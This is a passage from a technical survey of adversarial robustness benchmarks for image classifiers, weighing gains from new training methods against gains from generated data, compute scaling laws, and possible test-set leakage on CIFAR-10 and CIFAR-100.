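Methods matter more in other parts of the leaderboard than the small gaps above suggest. Among WRN-34-10 entries trained on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy rose almost five points, from 53.08% for TRADES in 2019 to 58.04% for the best method of 2022. Better data cannot explain this gain because these entries used no added images.

The true increase may be slightly larger. The TRADES entry on RobustBench uses an attack limit of 0.031, about 0.1/255 below the standard one. TRADES has a clean accuracy of 84.92%, so it loses about 32 points over the full attack range, or roughly four points for each 1/255. The weaker attack therefore raises its robust accuracy by about 0.4 points. This is as large as the advantage of most of the new methods in the table above, so entries with different attack limits are poor pairs for measuring small gains.

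Not all of the five points require a new loss. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 using TRADES with weight averaging and the Swish activation function, and it reached 55.13%. Adding CutMix raised this to 58.09%, slightly above the best WRN-34-10 entry without added images. These changes don't need more data, so they count as method gains in the broad sense, but they also show that a 2019 loss with a modern training recipe can match losses published years later.

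On CIFAR-100, the increase without added images is also substantial. According to RobustBench, a WRN-34-10 scored 28.86% in 2020 with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and 32.52% in 2024 with the decoupled KL loss and stronger augmentation. AWP attacks the network's weights as well as the images during training, which favors networks that tolerate small weight changes. The 3.66-point increase is about nine times the decoupled KL loss's advantage with 50 million generated images. This comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the baseline without generated images is four years older than the new method, while the baseline with them is only one year older.

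Scores also differ a great deal between methods among WRN-28-10 entries that used outside images from 80M-TI. The entry by Uesato and colleagues is at 56.03%, MART at 56.29%, the original entry by Carmon and colleagues at 59.53%, AWP at 60.04% and the 2020 recipe of Gowal and colleagues at 62.76%. This range of more than six points is wider than the range among WRN-34-10 entries without outside images, so extra data do not always bring methods' scores closer together.

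Some of the range comes from differences in the training recipe used with each method. In their 2020 experiments, Gowal and colleagues got 58.25% from MART with outside images, almost two points more than MART's leaderboard entry. Their own entry uses a stronger recipe and a new selection of outside images, so its data also differ slightly from those of the other entries.

These ranges are not directly comparable with the 0.4-point gaps. A range runs from the worst to the best of several entries, often from different years, while most of the small gaps are between a new method and a strong recent baseline. From AWP onward, the best score of a WRN-34-10 entry without added images rose by 1.87 points, which is more than any of the new methods gained with generated images but much less than five points.

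AWP scored 56.17% on a WRN-34-10 without outside images and 60.04% on a WRN-28-10 with them, a difference of 3.87 points. The WRN-34-10 is slightly larger and scored about 0.7 points higher in tests by Rebuffi and colleagues, so the data gain on a single network would probably be around 4.5 points. That is about half the 8.73-point gain for the WRN-70-16. AWP is designed to reduce overfitting, which may leave less for the outside images to improve, but the networks and training schedules also differ.

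### What matching leaves uncontrolled

Matching on the network's name is essential because model size has a large effect. With a million generated images, the recipe of Rebuffi and colleagues scored 3.47 points higher on the WRN-70-16 than on the WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues found a gap of 3.52 points between the same two networks with 50 million EDM images. Moving from the WRN-70-16 to the even larger WRN-106-16 added only 0.38 points to the Rebuffi recipe.

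Entries with the same architecture name may use different activation functions. RobustBench lists one variant as "WideResNet-28-10-PSSiLU", named for its adjustable version of Swish, but most rows show only the depth and width. Older entries are more likely to use ReLU, so readers comparing entries across several years may credit a loss function with part of the gain from a smoother activation.

Training length, which the leaderboard doesn't record, is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images for 400 epochs and reached 63.69%. With 2,400 epochs, it reached the 67.31% listed on the leaderboard. The method, images and batch size were the same, so longer training alone added 3.62 points. In a separate test with 5 million images, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 added 1.6 points.

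More images can appear to lower the score when training length differs. PORT scored 0.46 points lower than the WRN-28-10 entry of Rebuffi and colleagues, although it used ten times as many generated images and a slightly larger network. PORT trained for a quarter as many epochs, with a batch size one-eighth as large.

Leaderboard entries are also not always tested with the same attacks. On CIFAR-100, the 38.77% for the recipe of Wang and colleagues comes from an additional attack called MALT, while the decoupled KL entry has only an AutoAttack result. AutoAttack alone gave 38.83% for the Wang recipe, so the gap between the two entries is 0.35 points under AutoAttack instead of 0.41.

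Self-selection is harder to correct for. Researchers decide which networks to submit, and they have little reason to write a paper about a loss that only matches the baseline. The leaderboard would therefore show small positive differences even if many of the methods had no effect, because a method with a lucky run is more likely to appear. That HAT, the decoupled KL loss and the new architecture are ahead in every pair is thus weaker evidence that they work. The large gains from extra data are much less likely to result from selection, since luck could not plausibly produce an eight-point gain.

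### Extra data against other attacks

These comparisons use one threat model per benchmark, and training and testing use the same kind of attack. On CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean limit of 0.5, the WRN-70-16 series in the list by Wang and colleagues looks similar, scoring 74.50% without added images, 80.42% with 1 million DDPM images and 84.86% with 50 million EDM images.

The benefit varies more when the attacks at test time are unfamiliar. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a leaderboard with nine types of attack, including color shifts, small spatial distortions and changes based on JPEG compression, each at 20 strengths. A network's score on each attack is its accuracy divided by that of a ResNet-18 trained specifically against that attack, multiplied by 100. The leaderboard reports the average and lowest scores.

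To measure the effect of extra data, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times with the million DDPM images that Gowal and colleagues had published and three times without them. The attack used in training was limited by a measure of how different the altered image looked from the original, rather than by the change to each pixel. With the generated images, the average ratio rose clearly, to 69.14. The best network on their leaderboard had 67.76, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the experiment used weaker versions of some attacks. The lowest ratio was about the same with and without the images. They concluded that extra data help on average but not against every attack.

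The result for the lowest ratio could partly reflect how hard that test is. The highest value on their leaderboard was only 3.30 out of 100, so every network failed almost completely against at least one attack, and a modest improvement would be hard to see. Spatial distortions were generally the hardest to resist. The ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, perhaps because the larger networks adapted too closely to the attack they were trained on.

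## Scaling studies of data amount, data quality and computing power

In 2023 Wang and colleagues set a CIFAR-10 record with TRADES, a loss that was already four years old. They kept the loss and varied the number and quality of the generated images. Because they did this in many steps, their experiments show where additional images stop helping, which comparing two leaderboard entries cannot show. Later studies fitted curves to hundreds of training runs. Researchers can use such a curve to express a new method's gain as the amount of data or computing power that would produce the same score.

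### More images at a fixed training length

For the table below, Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs at a batch size of 512. Every epoch has 50,000 images, so every run takes the same amount of training. When generated images are used, 30% of the images in each epoch are real.

| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Epoch of the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
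| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 91 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 171 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 274 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 365 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 395 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | 394 |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% | 395 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 395 |

The first million images add 8.98 points with the method, network and training budget unchanged, so this gain comes from the data alone. The next 49 million add only 1.18 points. The second figure slightly understates the value of more images, because the first million were the top-scoring fifth of a larger batch, while the bigger sets are unfiltered.

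Much of the gain probably comes from preventing robust overfitting. Without generated images, the network peaks in the first quarter of training, but with 500,000 it keeps improving almost to the last epoch.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau after 500,000 images to the network's limited capacity, but training length must also play a part. Training for 400 epochs uses about 14 million generated images, counting repeats. If these are drawn at random, they include about 10 million different images from a set of 20 million, or about 12 million from a set of 50 million, so most of the larger set is never used. With 20 million images, longer training added 3.62 points, almost all of them in the first 1,600 epochs. The value of a large image set therefore depends on having enough compute to go through it.

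### Better images from the same training data

A diffusion model makes better images when it removes noise in more steps, up to a point. Wang and colleagues used this to vary image quality without retraining the generator. Each row below describes a WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from the same EDM generator.

| Sampling steps | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% |
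| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% |

Going from 5 steps to 20 adds 5.57 points and takes about eight more hours of image generation on four GPUs. Even the 5-step images, which are far from realistic by FID, add 3.4 points compared with using no generated images. In a separate test with an older diffusion model, a better sampling procedure lowered FID from 10.06 to 2.98 and raised robust accuracy from 60.53% to 61.46%.

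A better FID doesn't always give a better result. Images generated in 20 steps by the version of EDM without class inputs had an FID of 1.96 and gave 62.45%, slightly less than the 10-step images in the table, which had a worse FID. Errors in the 20-step images' pseudo-labels may be the reason.

The generator's own training data can matter more than any of this. On TinyImageNet, the result was 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with images from an EDM trained only on the benchmark's training set, and 31.30% with images from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet.

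### A formula for model size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues kept the training recipe of Wang and colleagues, including the TRADES loss and its penalty weight, and varied everything else over a wide range. They used seven generator settings:

| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Images per training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 5, 10 or 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 5, 10 or 30 million |
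| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 5 to 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 5, 10 or 30 million |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 5 to 100 million |
| PFGM++, a relative of diffusion models | 18 | 1.76 | 5 to 100 million |
| Discriminator guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 5 to 100 million |

The study trained eight WideResNets on each training set, from a WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to a WRN-82-16 with 316 million. For the generators whose training sets went up to 100 million images, it used five set sizes. In total, there were 232 combinations of network and training set. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image only once. The training sets contained no real CIFAR-10 images.

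They then fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss that comes from the network being too small, and it shrinks toward zero as the network grows. The second is the loss that comes from having too few images. $E'$ is what remains with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images of the given quality. Quality enters through FID:

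$$E' = E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\epsilon}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}$$

The two fitted exponents are almost equal, at $\alpha=0.24$ for network size and $\beta=0.23$ for data. The other constants are $E=0.48$, $B=9.89$, $A=6.69$, $\zeta=-0.28$ and $\epsilon=0.16$. (Here $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ are not the TRADES penalty or the attack limit.) Worse images raise the floor $E'$ because $\epsilon$ is positive, and lower $B'$ because $\zeta$ is negative. The lower $B'$ means that adding more bad images removes less loss than adding more good ones.

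A second fit predicts accuracy from the loss $L$. For networks trained on the discriminator-guided images, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is about $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, and AutoAttack accuracy is about one point lower. Together, the two fits imply that improving FID from 6.79 to 1.65 raises accuracy by about 3.7 points with 5 million images and 5.8 points with 100 million, so image quality matters more when there are more images.

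Training takes about $7822\,ND$ arithmetic operations. For language models, the usual factor is 6. The factor is much larger here partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and partly because of the attack. One TRADES update with ten attack steps takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes through the network, nine times as much as an ordinary update.

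For a fixed compute budget, a larger network size $N$ means fewer training images $D$. To minimize the loss, both should grow roughly with the square root of the budget. With ten times the compute, the network should be about three times as large and trained on about three times as many images.

Each image appears only once in training, so doubling $D$ doubles both the number of different images and the length of training. The data term therefore combines the two effects, unlike the table from Wang and colleagues, which gives the gain from extra data at a fixed training budget.

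### Testing the fit, and a record without a new loss

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula without two generator settings, the 6-step EDM and PFGM++, and it predicted the losses for both well. It did poorly on the 5-step EDM images, so they also tried a more complicated formula in which bad images limit the benefit of adding more images. They also excluded networks under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest networks did worse than the formula predicts. Including them changed the constants only slightly.

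The more interesting test was to train new networks at the sizes the fits recommended. The record to beat was 70.69%, which Wang and colleagues had reached with a WRN-70-16. According to the fits, that network was too large for its training budget and had trained on too few images.

A WRN-82-8 trained with the same compute reached 71.59%. It has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, so it could train on roughly 340 million images, counting repeats, instead of 100 million. Another network reached 71.7% after training on 300 million generated images, each used once, and no real images. The largest, a WRN-94-16, trained on 500 million images (300 million different ones, some used twice) and reached 73.71%.

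The published constants imply that the WRN-94-16 should beat the earlier record by about three points, and it did, by 3.02. For the WRN-82-8 they imply a gain of roughly half a point, and the actual gain was 0.90. The agreement for the WRN-94-16 is impressive because its training set was five times as large as the largest one used to fit the constants. But these are single runs, and all but one included some real CIFAR-10 images, unlike the fitted runs.

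None of these gains comes from a new training loss, though on the leaderboard the new record looks just like an entry for a new method. The WRN-94-16 took about seven times as much compute as the earlier record holder, and its images came from three generators, two of them slightly better than the one used for the earlier record. The WRN-82-8 used no more compute than the earlier record holder, so its gain comes mostly from dividing the same budget differently. Bartoldson and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate and the share of real images, which may have helped a little.

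The old architecture family gained 0.90 points over WRN-70-16 from a better choice of network size, more than twice the 0.38 points by which the new architecture of Peng and colleagues beat the same network. Matching leaderboard entries by network name can therefore hold an old method to a bad allocation of compute between network size and images. A compute-matched comparison would give both methods the same number of operations and let each use its own best combination of the two.

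### Restating a method gain as data or compute

Suppose that a new method adds one point to a network trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65. How many more images would have had the same effect? One point of accuracy corresponds to a fall in loss of $0.01/0.7496 = 0.0133$. At this FID, $B'$ is 7.53, so the data term is $7.53/(10^8)^{0.23} = 0.1088$. It has to fall to 0.0955, which requires multiplying the number of images by

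$$\left(\frac{0.1088}{0.0955}\right)^{1/0.23} \approx 1.8$$

The method improves robustness about as much as adding 80 million images would. Training a network of the same size on those extra images would take 80% more compute. If the network can grow too, and the starting point is the best allocation of the earlier record's budget, gaining one point takes about twice the compute. The more complicated formula gives the same factor of 1.8 for images. At this scale, the 0.4-point gains of several leaderboard methods are equivalent to using about a quarter more images.

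The same point costs more as the training set grows:

| Images already in use | Multiple that buys one point | Points from doubling the images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 25 million | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 million | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A method can show a negative interaction with the amount of data even if it always helps as much as doubling the number of images. Such a method's gain in points would halve, from 2.4 at 5 million images to 1.2 at 100 million.

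Huang and colleagues' feature alignment may be an example. On a ViT-B/2, a vision transformer, it added 1.27 points in a 500-epoch run (25 million training images, counting repeats) and 0.72 points in a 2,000-epoch run (100 million). A constant multiple would shrink the 1.27-point gain to about 0.9, which is not far from 0.72 given the noise. However, the constants behind this estimate come from WideResNets, and the longer run's baseline comes from another paper.

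A method's gain can sometimes be measured as a multiple of training length, by training the old method for longer until it catches up. This is more reliable than calculating the multiple from a formula. With a million generated images, alignment was worth about as much as doubling the training length.

The conversion fails in several situations. At 100 million images, the data term is worth only 8.2 points, so no number of additional images could match a larger gain. A method that changes the shape of the curve, for instance by lowering the floor, has a different multiple at every scale. CutMix is an extreme case that no single multiple can describe, because on the WRN-28-10 it added three points without extra images but lowered the score by one with outside images.

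Most published experiments also lie outside the fitted range. The formula was fitted only to datasets of at least 5 million images and assumes that each image appears once, whereas a typical paper trains for hundreds of epochs on 50,000 real images, perhaps with a million generated ones. A new loss function may also change how loss relates to accuracy, so the calculation should start from the accuracy gain, as it does here, not the loss.

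### The predicted ceiling near 90%

With perfect images, an infinite network and infinite data, the loss would fall to $E=0.48$, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy under PGD. With images as good as the discriminator-guided ones, the minimum loss would be higher and the maximum accuracy would be about 84%.

These are long extrapolations. The more complicated formula has $E=0.52$, which lowers the ceiling for perfect images to about 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple curve with no floor to the best results at each budget. At $10^{25}$ operations, about 7,000 times the compute of their largest run, the three fits predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 for PFGM++ images, or accuracies of about 88% to 79%. All three imply slow progress, but with different limits.

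To find out whether the ceiling is real, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed the original object or turned it into something else, such as a horse that now looks like a dog. Without those images, the network's score rises to 79.49%.

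Three people from the same research group are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than the people. The match with the fitted ceiling could also be partly luck. But the invalid images are good evidence that 100% is the wrong goal for this benchmark.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with perfect images, reaching human performance by scaling would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. They conclude that the field needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures. Their record came from resources and how they allocated them, but their scaling curve gives a strong reason to work on methods. Near the ceiling, each additional point requires so much data and compute that even a small method gain is valuable.

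### Compute without more data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had asked a similar question with much less data in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the loss (ordinary adversarial training or TRADES), network size, activation function, number of attack steps and training length. They also compared training with and without a million generated images, the most they added.

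They fitted a power law to the best AutoAttack result at each level of compute and found that accuracy grows with compute to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute would then raise accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%, a gain of 1.4 points. Because the exponent is rounded, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points. The constants of Bartoldson and colleagues give a gain of about three points for a tenfold increase at the budget of the earlier record. One likely reason for the difference is that Bartoldson and colleagues' training sets grow along with the compute.

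Debenedetti and colleagues also found that the choice of loss and weight averaging made a large difference without generated images but a smaller one with them, while network size became more important. This fits the controlled experiments, in which adding extra images shrank several method gains.

Their most sobering result was a failed reproduction. They rebuilt the training set-up of a published WRN-70-16 with a million generated images, checked it carefully and got 59.92% instead of 63.58%. Some of the gap may come from training length, since it is unclear how long the published model was trained. Still, the 3.66-point gap between two versions of nominally the same method is several times the gain of most new methods on the leaderboard. A baseline retrained for a new paper could be off by as much.

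Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, separated data from compute more cleanly. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and used more epochs for smaller subsets, so a network with half the images trained on each one twice as often. Doubling the number of images added about five points. More compute on the same images helped much less, and its benefit leveled off. After long training, a convolutional network and a much simpler fully connected one had similar scores, so architecture mattered surprisingly little.

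Prach and Lampert's five points per doubling don't carry over to RobustBench. They measured certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which they can prove that no allowed change alters the prediction. Their networks get this guarantee from a constraint that the output can never change by more than the input does, not from adversarial training. They also allowed changes only up to a Euclidean distance of 36/255, compared with 0.5 on the leaderboard.

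### Data scale in models without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of training data. It tests 36 existing vision models, which other groups had trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks changed colors, covered images with geometric patterns, inserted objects, and used existing sets of corrupted photographs and artistic renditions. They did not use gradients or an ℓ∞ limit. The paper measures the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change.

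When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the amount of training data and model size together, ten times the data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times the parameters lowered it by 12.5. Without accounting for model size, the estimate for ten times the data was 3.2 points, but the models with more data also tended to be larger. Over the whole range of training sets, accounting for model size reduces the estimated effect of data from about 13 points to 2.

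The smaller estimate doesn't isolate the effect of data either, because the models also differ in architecture, training objective and how carefully their images were selected. The most robust model was DINOv2-G, with a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million curated images. Some models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. The number of images is a poor measure of data when quality varies this much. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues can correct for quality only because all the images it covers are imitations of the same 50,000 photographs.

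## Tests of how closely generated images resemble the test set

Pan and colleagues suggest that huge generated datasets improve robustness scores because some of their millions of images closely resemble the benchmark's test images. On this account, classifiers "effectively train on near-duplicates of test instances", and RobustBench overestimates how well their robustness generalizes. If this is right, part of the apparent gain from extra data would disappear on new test images.

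These tests measured similarity between image features rather than pixels. Generated datasets were more similar to the test set than the original training data was. The test images that benefited most from generated data were the ones with the closest matches. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, could give robustness comparable to training on the full dataset.

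All three findings could be true even if the scores are not inflated at all.

### Close matches in a large sample

Larger samples contain closer matches to the test images. If images vary in $k$ independent ways, the distance from a test image to the nearest of $N$ random images shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-1/k}$. A set of 50 million images is 1,000 times as large as the CIFAR-10 training set, so with an illustrative value of $k=25$, its nearest matches would be about 24% closer. The same would hold for 50 million new photographs, so greater similarity to the test set is not by itself a sign that test data has leaked.

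Comparing sets of equal size is more informative, and Gowal and colleagues did this in their 2021 nearest-neighbor analysis. With 10,000 training, 10,000 test and 10,000 generated images in the pool, images from a perfect generator would have a third of their nearest neighbors in each group.

| Source of the 10,000 images | Neighbor is a training image | Neighbor is a test image | Neighbor is from the same source |
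|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% |
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% |
| Mixup of training images | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% |

None of the generators produces images that are clearly closer to the test set than to the training set. For DDPM, the numbers of images with their nearest neighbor in each set differ by only 12 out of 10,000. For StyleGAN2, 91 more images have their nearest neighbor in the training set. Gowal and colleagues read this as slight memorization, but the standard error is about 74 images, so it could be chance. When they repeated the analysis with features from a perceptual similarity measure, DDPM's images were more clearly closer to the training set (31.20% against 26.39% for the test set), which is the opposite of what a leak from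 the test set would produce.

The analysis measures similarity by distance in Inception features, which Gowal and colleagues warn is inaccurate. Its pool also held only a fifth of the training images, so the analysis would miss much of any copying from the rest. The result doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, because 50 million generated images may include a close match for nearly every test image even though a single one is no more likely to resemble a test image than a training image. If so, those 50 million images would also include a close match for nearly every other image of the same kind.

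The WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained only on DDPM images scored 5.74 points lower on the CIFAR-10 test set than on 10,000 new images from the same generator. If the network had effectively trained on copies of the test images, one would not expect it to score lower on them than on unseen generated images. This is only weak evidence against copying, because generated images can be easy to classify. With BigGAN images, the gap was 51.61 points.

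### What an untouched test set guarantees

Let $f$ be the finished classifier, $R_T(f)$ its robust accuracy on the test set $T$, and $R_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$ its robust accuracy on the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that the test images come from. If the test images are a random sample from $\mathcal{D}$ and nobody used them to build the generator, train the classifier or choose the settings, then

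$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[R_T(f)\big] = R_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$$

A generator trained only on training images has no access to the test set, so close matches between generated and test images may simply mean that it covers the distribution well. However close the matches are, the test score is still exactly right on average, because a new test set from the same distribution would have matches just as close and the classifier would do just as well on it.

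Part of Pan and colleagues' claim still holds despite this objection. The equation is about images like those in CIFAR-10, a narrow set of tiny pictures in ten classes. A generator that produces many images throughout this narrow range could raise the CIFAR-10 score more than it raises robustness on other pictures. The score would be correct for CIFAR-10 but a worse guide to robustness in general. It would also be a worse guide to what a training method can do with 50,000 images, because a classifier needs to generalize less when it has trained on something similar to every test image.

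The link between similarity and improvement may also arise because some test images are more typical than others. A plain side view of a truck, for example, has many close matches in any large set of trucks, and it may also be easier to protect against attacks. One way to check this would be to generate two equally large sets with the same generator and train on only one. If improvements follow similarity to the unused set just as closely, typicality explains the pattern. If they follow similarity to the set used for training more closely, the particular matches matter. Even then, the matches would not be a leak, since classifiers are supposed to generalize by learning from similar examples.

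### Choosing the most similar 1%

The 1% result is the most striking of the three but also the hardest to interpret, because the images were chosen for their similarity to the test set. The equation above therefore does not apply to a classifier trained on them.

Selecting generated images by looking at test images can carry a lot of information about the test set. One percent of a million generated images is 10,000, or one for each test image. In principle, picking 10,000 images out of a million can convey about 80,000 bits, while a complete list of the test set's labels takes only about 33,000. The real amount is surely far smaller, but if training on the selected images gives a good score on the same test set, that is not evidence that the full generated dataset has an unfair advantage, because nobody selected the full dataset that way.

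How surprising the result is also depends on how well a random 1% would do. In the 400-epoch experiments of Wang and colleagues, 50 million generated images gave 64.53% robust accuracy. Using 1% as many, 500,000, gave 62.76%, less than two points lower, without using the test images to select them. The result would be much more impressive if the full set had only a million images, because a random 10,000 would probably add very little. In the same experiments, a million images gave 63.35% and 50,000 gave only 55.71%.

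Images close to the test set may also be better images in general. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) used a discriminator to rank 6 million DDPM images by realism, divided them into ten equal groups, and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. The most realistic group gave the highest robust accuracy, and the groups differed by up to four points. Selecting images by similarity to the test set would also favor realistic ones.

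Large generated datasets are probably highly redundant, and a small, well-chosen subset may provide most of the benefit. Training on fewer images could reduce computation, but a usable method would have to select them effectively using training images as the reference instead of test images.

### Duplicates and other real leaks

Test data leaks when test images, or information about them, get into training. 80M-TI contains the CIFAR-10 test images, so anyone who takes extra training images from it without filtering may take those too.

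When Gowal and colleagues built their extra training set for a 2020 study, they removed duplicates of test images before ranking the rest. Carmon and colleagues removed from theirs every image within a Euclidean distance of 2000/255 of a test image, a typical difference of about 36 out of 255 in each color value.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* contains a rare measurement of how much such a leak can matter. Uesato and colleagues removed only exact duplicates for the first version of the paper. For the later version, they also removed near-duplicates, using GIST descriptors, which summarize an image's overall layout. Robust accuracies were roughly 0.5 to 2 points higher in the first version in all experiments.

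Even this probably overstates the leak. The stricter filter removed about a million images, or around 100 for every test image, and many of these must have been merely similar to test images. Removing similar images only around the test set makes the test harder than it would be with new images, because the training data then has unusually few images like those in the test. Deleting the generated images closest to the test set to check Pan and colleagues' claim would have the same problem, since the score would probably fall even if it had not been inflated.

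Barz and Denzler (2019) found in *Do we train on test data?* that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in CIFAR's own training sets. A generator trained on these duplicates can produce near-copies of test images without access to the test set. This breaks the assumption behind the equation above, but the duplicates also affect classifiers trained without generated images.

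On CIFAR-10, the duplicates are about 330 test images, so they could explain at most 3.3 of the 8.98 points that Wang and colleagues gained from a million generated images. Their actual contribution is probably far smaller and could be negative, because a network trained without generated images sees each real image many more times and has more chances to memorize it. On CIFAR-100, the limit is ten points, too loose to rule out much. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images in a test set called ciFAIR. Running AutoAttack on existing leaderboard networks with ciFAIR would show how much the duplicates matter.

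People can also leak information about the test set by making choices based on test results. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues avoided this by using 1,024 separate validation images to decide when to stop training. Rice and colleagues compared choosing a checkpoint on validation images with choosing it on the test set. Using the test set raised the score by only 0.2 points, which suggests that the effect is small. Picking the best of several generators by test score could add a few tenths of a point for the same reason. Choosing a generator by FID leaks no test-set information if the real images in the comparison come from the training set, and only a few bits if they come from the test set.

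### Robust accuracy on other test sets

If high scores depended on similarity to one test set, they should not carry over to others. Croce and colleagues measured robust accuracy on three variants of CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with the same limits as on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 consists of new images collected in much the same way as the originals, CINIC-10 adds pictures from another source, and CIFAR-10-C has corruptions such as noise and blur. Networks that were more robust on CIFAR-10 were generally more robust on all three.

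*OODRobustBench* extends this check to 706 robust models. It also finds that robustness falls severely under distribution shift but has a strong linear relationship with robustness on the original distribution.

These results are reassuring about the rankings as a whole, but they don't rule out moderate inflation. If every network trained on generated images scored two points too high on CIFAR-10, the correlation across networks whose scores differ by tens of points would hardly change. Detecting such inflation requires checking whether networks trained on generated images do worse on the new test sets than other networks with the same CIFAR-10 score. The analysis by Croce and colleagues also dates from 2021, so it does not cover today's leading networks, which trained on up to 300 million generated images.

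The alternative test sets also have problems. CINIC-10 contains CIFAR-10 test images, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020), which removed them before using it. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images. They come from 80M-TI, so a network trained on outside images from that collection may have trained on some of them. This is not a concern for networks that used only generated images.

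### An experiment with two test sets

Two test sets, A and B, from the same distribution would make it easy to test whether the most similar 1% of generated images works because it matches particular test images. Ideally both sets would be new, but randomly splitting the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 would take less work and be nearly as good, provided that any duplicates go into the same half.

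From one large generated dataset, the experimenter selects the 1% most similar to A, the 1% most similar to B, and a random 1%. Each selection then trains the same network with the same loss and budget, and each network faces both test sets:

| Generated images used | Robust accuracy on A | Robust accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% most similar to A | $R_{AA}$ | $R_{AB}$ |
| 1% most similar to B | $R_{BA}$ | $R_{BB}$ |
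| Random 1% | $R_{RA}$ | $R_{RB}$ |

Two quantities summarize the result:

$$\text{test-specific advantage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(R_{AA}-R_{BA}) + (R_{BB}-R_{AB})\big]$$

$$\text{general benefit of selection} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(R_{AB}+R_{BA}) - (R_{RA}+R_{RB})\big]$$

A large test-specific advantage would mean that the selected images help mainly with the test images used to choose them. If the general benefit is large instead, the selection finds images useful for the whole distribution, and the 1% result is about efficient training. Both effects could be positive, so the interpretation of the original finding depends on their relative size.

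The test-specific advantage is also easy to measure. Differences in difficulty between halves A and B cancel out, and so does luck in training if it makes a network better or worse on both halves equally. If the two networks disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so even a one-point advantage should be detectable.

This experiment concerns the selected 1%. To find out whether the full datasets inflate RobustBench scores, researchers could take two networks, one trained with generated images and one without, and compare the data gain on the CIFAR-10 test set with the gain on new images. If the networks disagree on 15% of the images, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 0.95 points with the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.1. That is small enough to detect the loss of half of a nine-point gain, but not the loss of a single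 point. With 10,000 new images, the standard error would fall to about 0.55 points.

A smaller gain on the new test images would still need a control, since any improvement might shrink on a slightly different or harder test set. One possible control is the gain from a larger network trained without generated images, measured on the same two test sets. If that gain shrinks by the same proportion, the new test images are probably just harder. If only the gain from generated images shrinks, Pan and colleagues are right that the benchmark overstates it.

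## How papers on new training methods choose their baselines

Researchers who propose a new training method choose the baseline for it, and the same score can be a record against one baseline and no gain against another. On both CIFAR tables of RobustBench, four of the top eight entries build on a network that had already been adversarially trained. The obvious baseline for such an entry is the network it started from. The leaderboard instead ranks the entry against all the others in the table, so it can place near the top even if its method added no robustness.

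### MeanSparse and the attack fitted to it

MeanSparse inserts an operator into a robust network that has already been trained. The operator replaces an internal feature with its mean when the two are close, and leaves larger deviations unchanged. The idea is that an attack mostly causes small shifts in the features, while the differences between a cat and a truck are large enough to survive.

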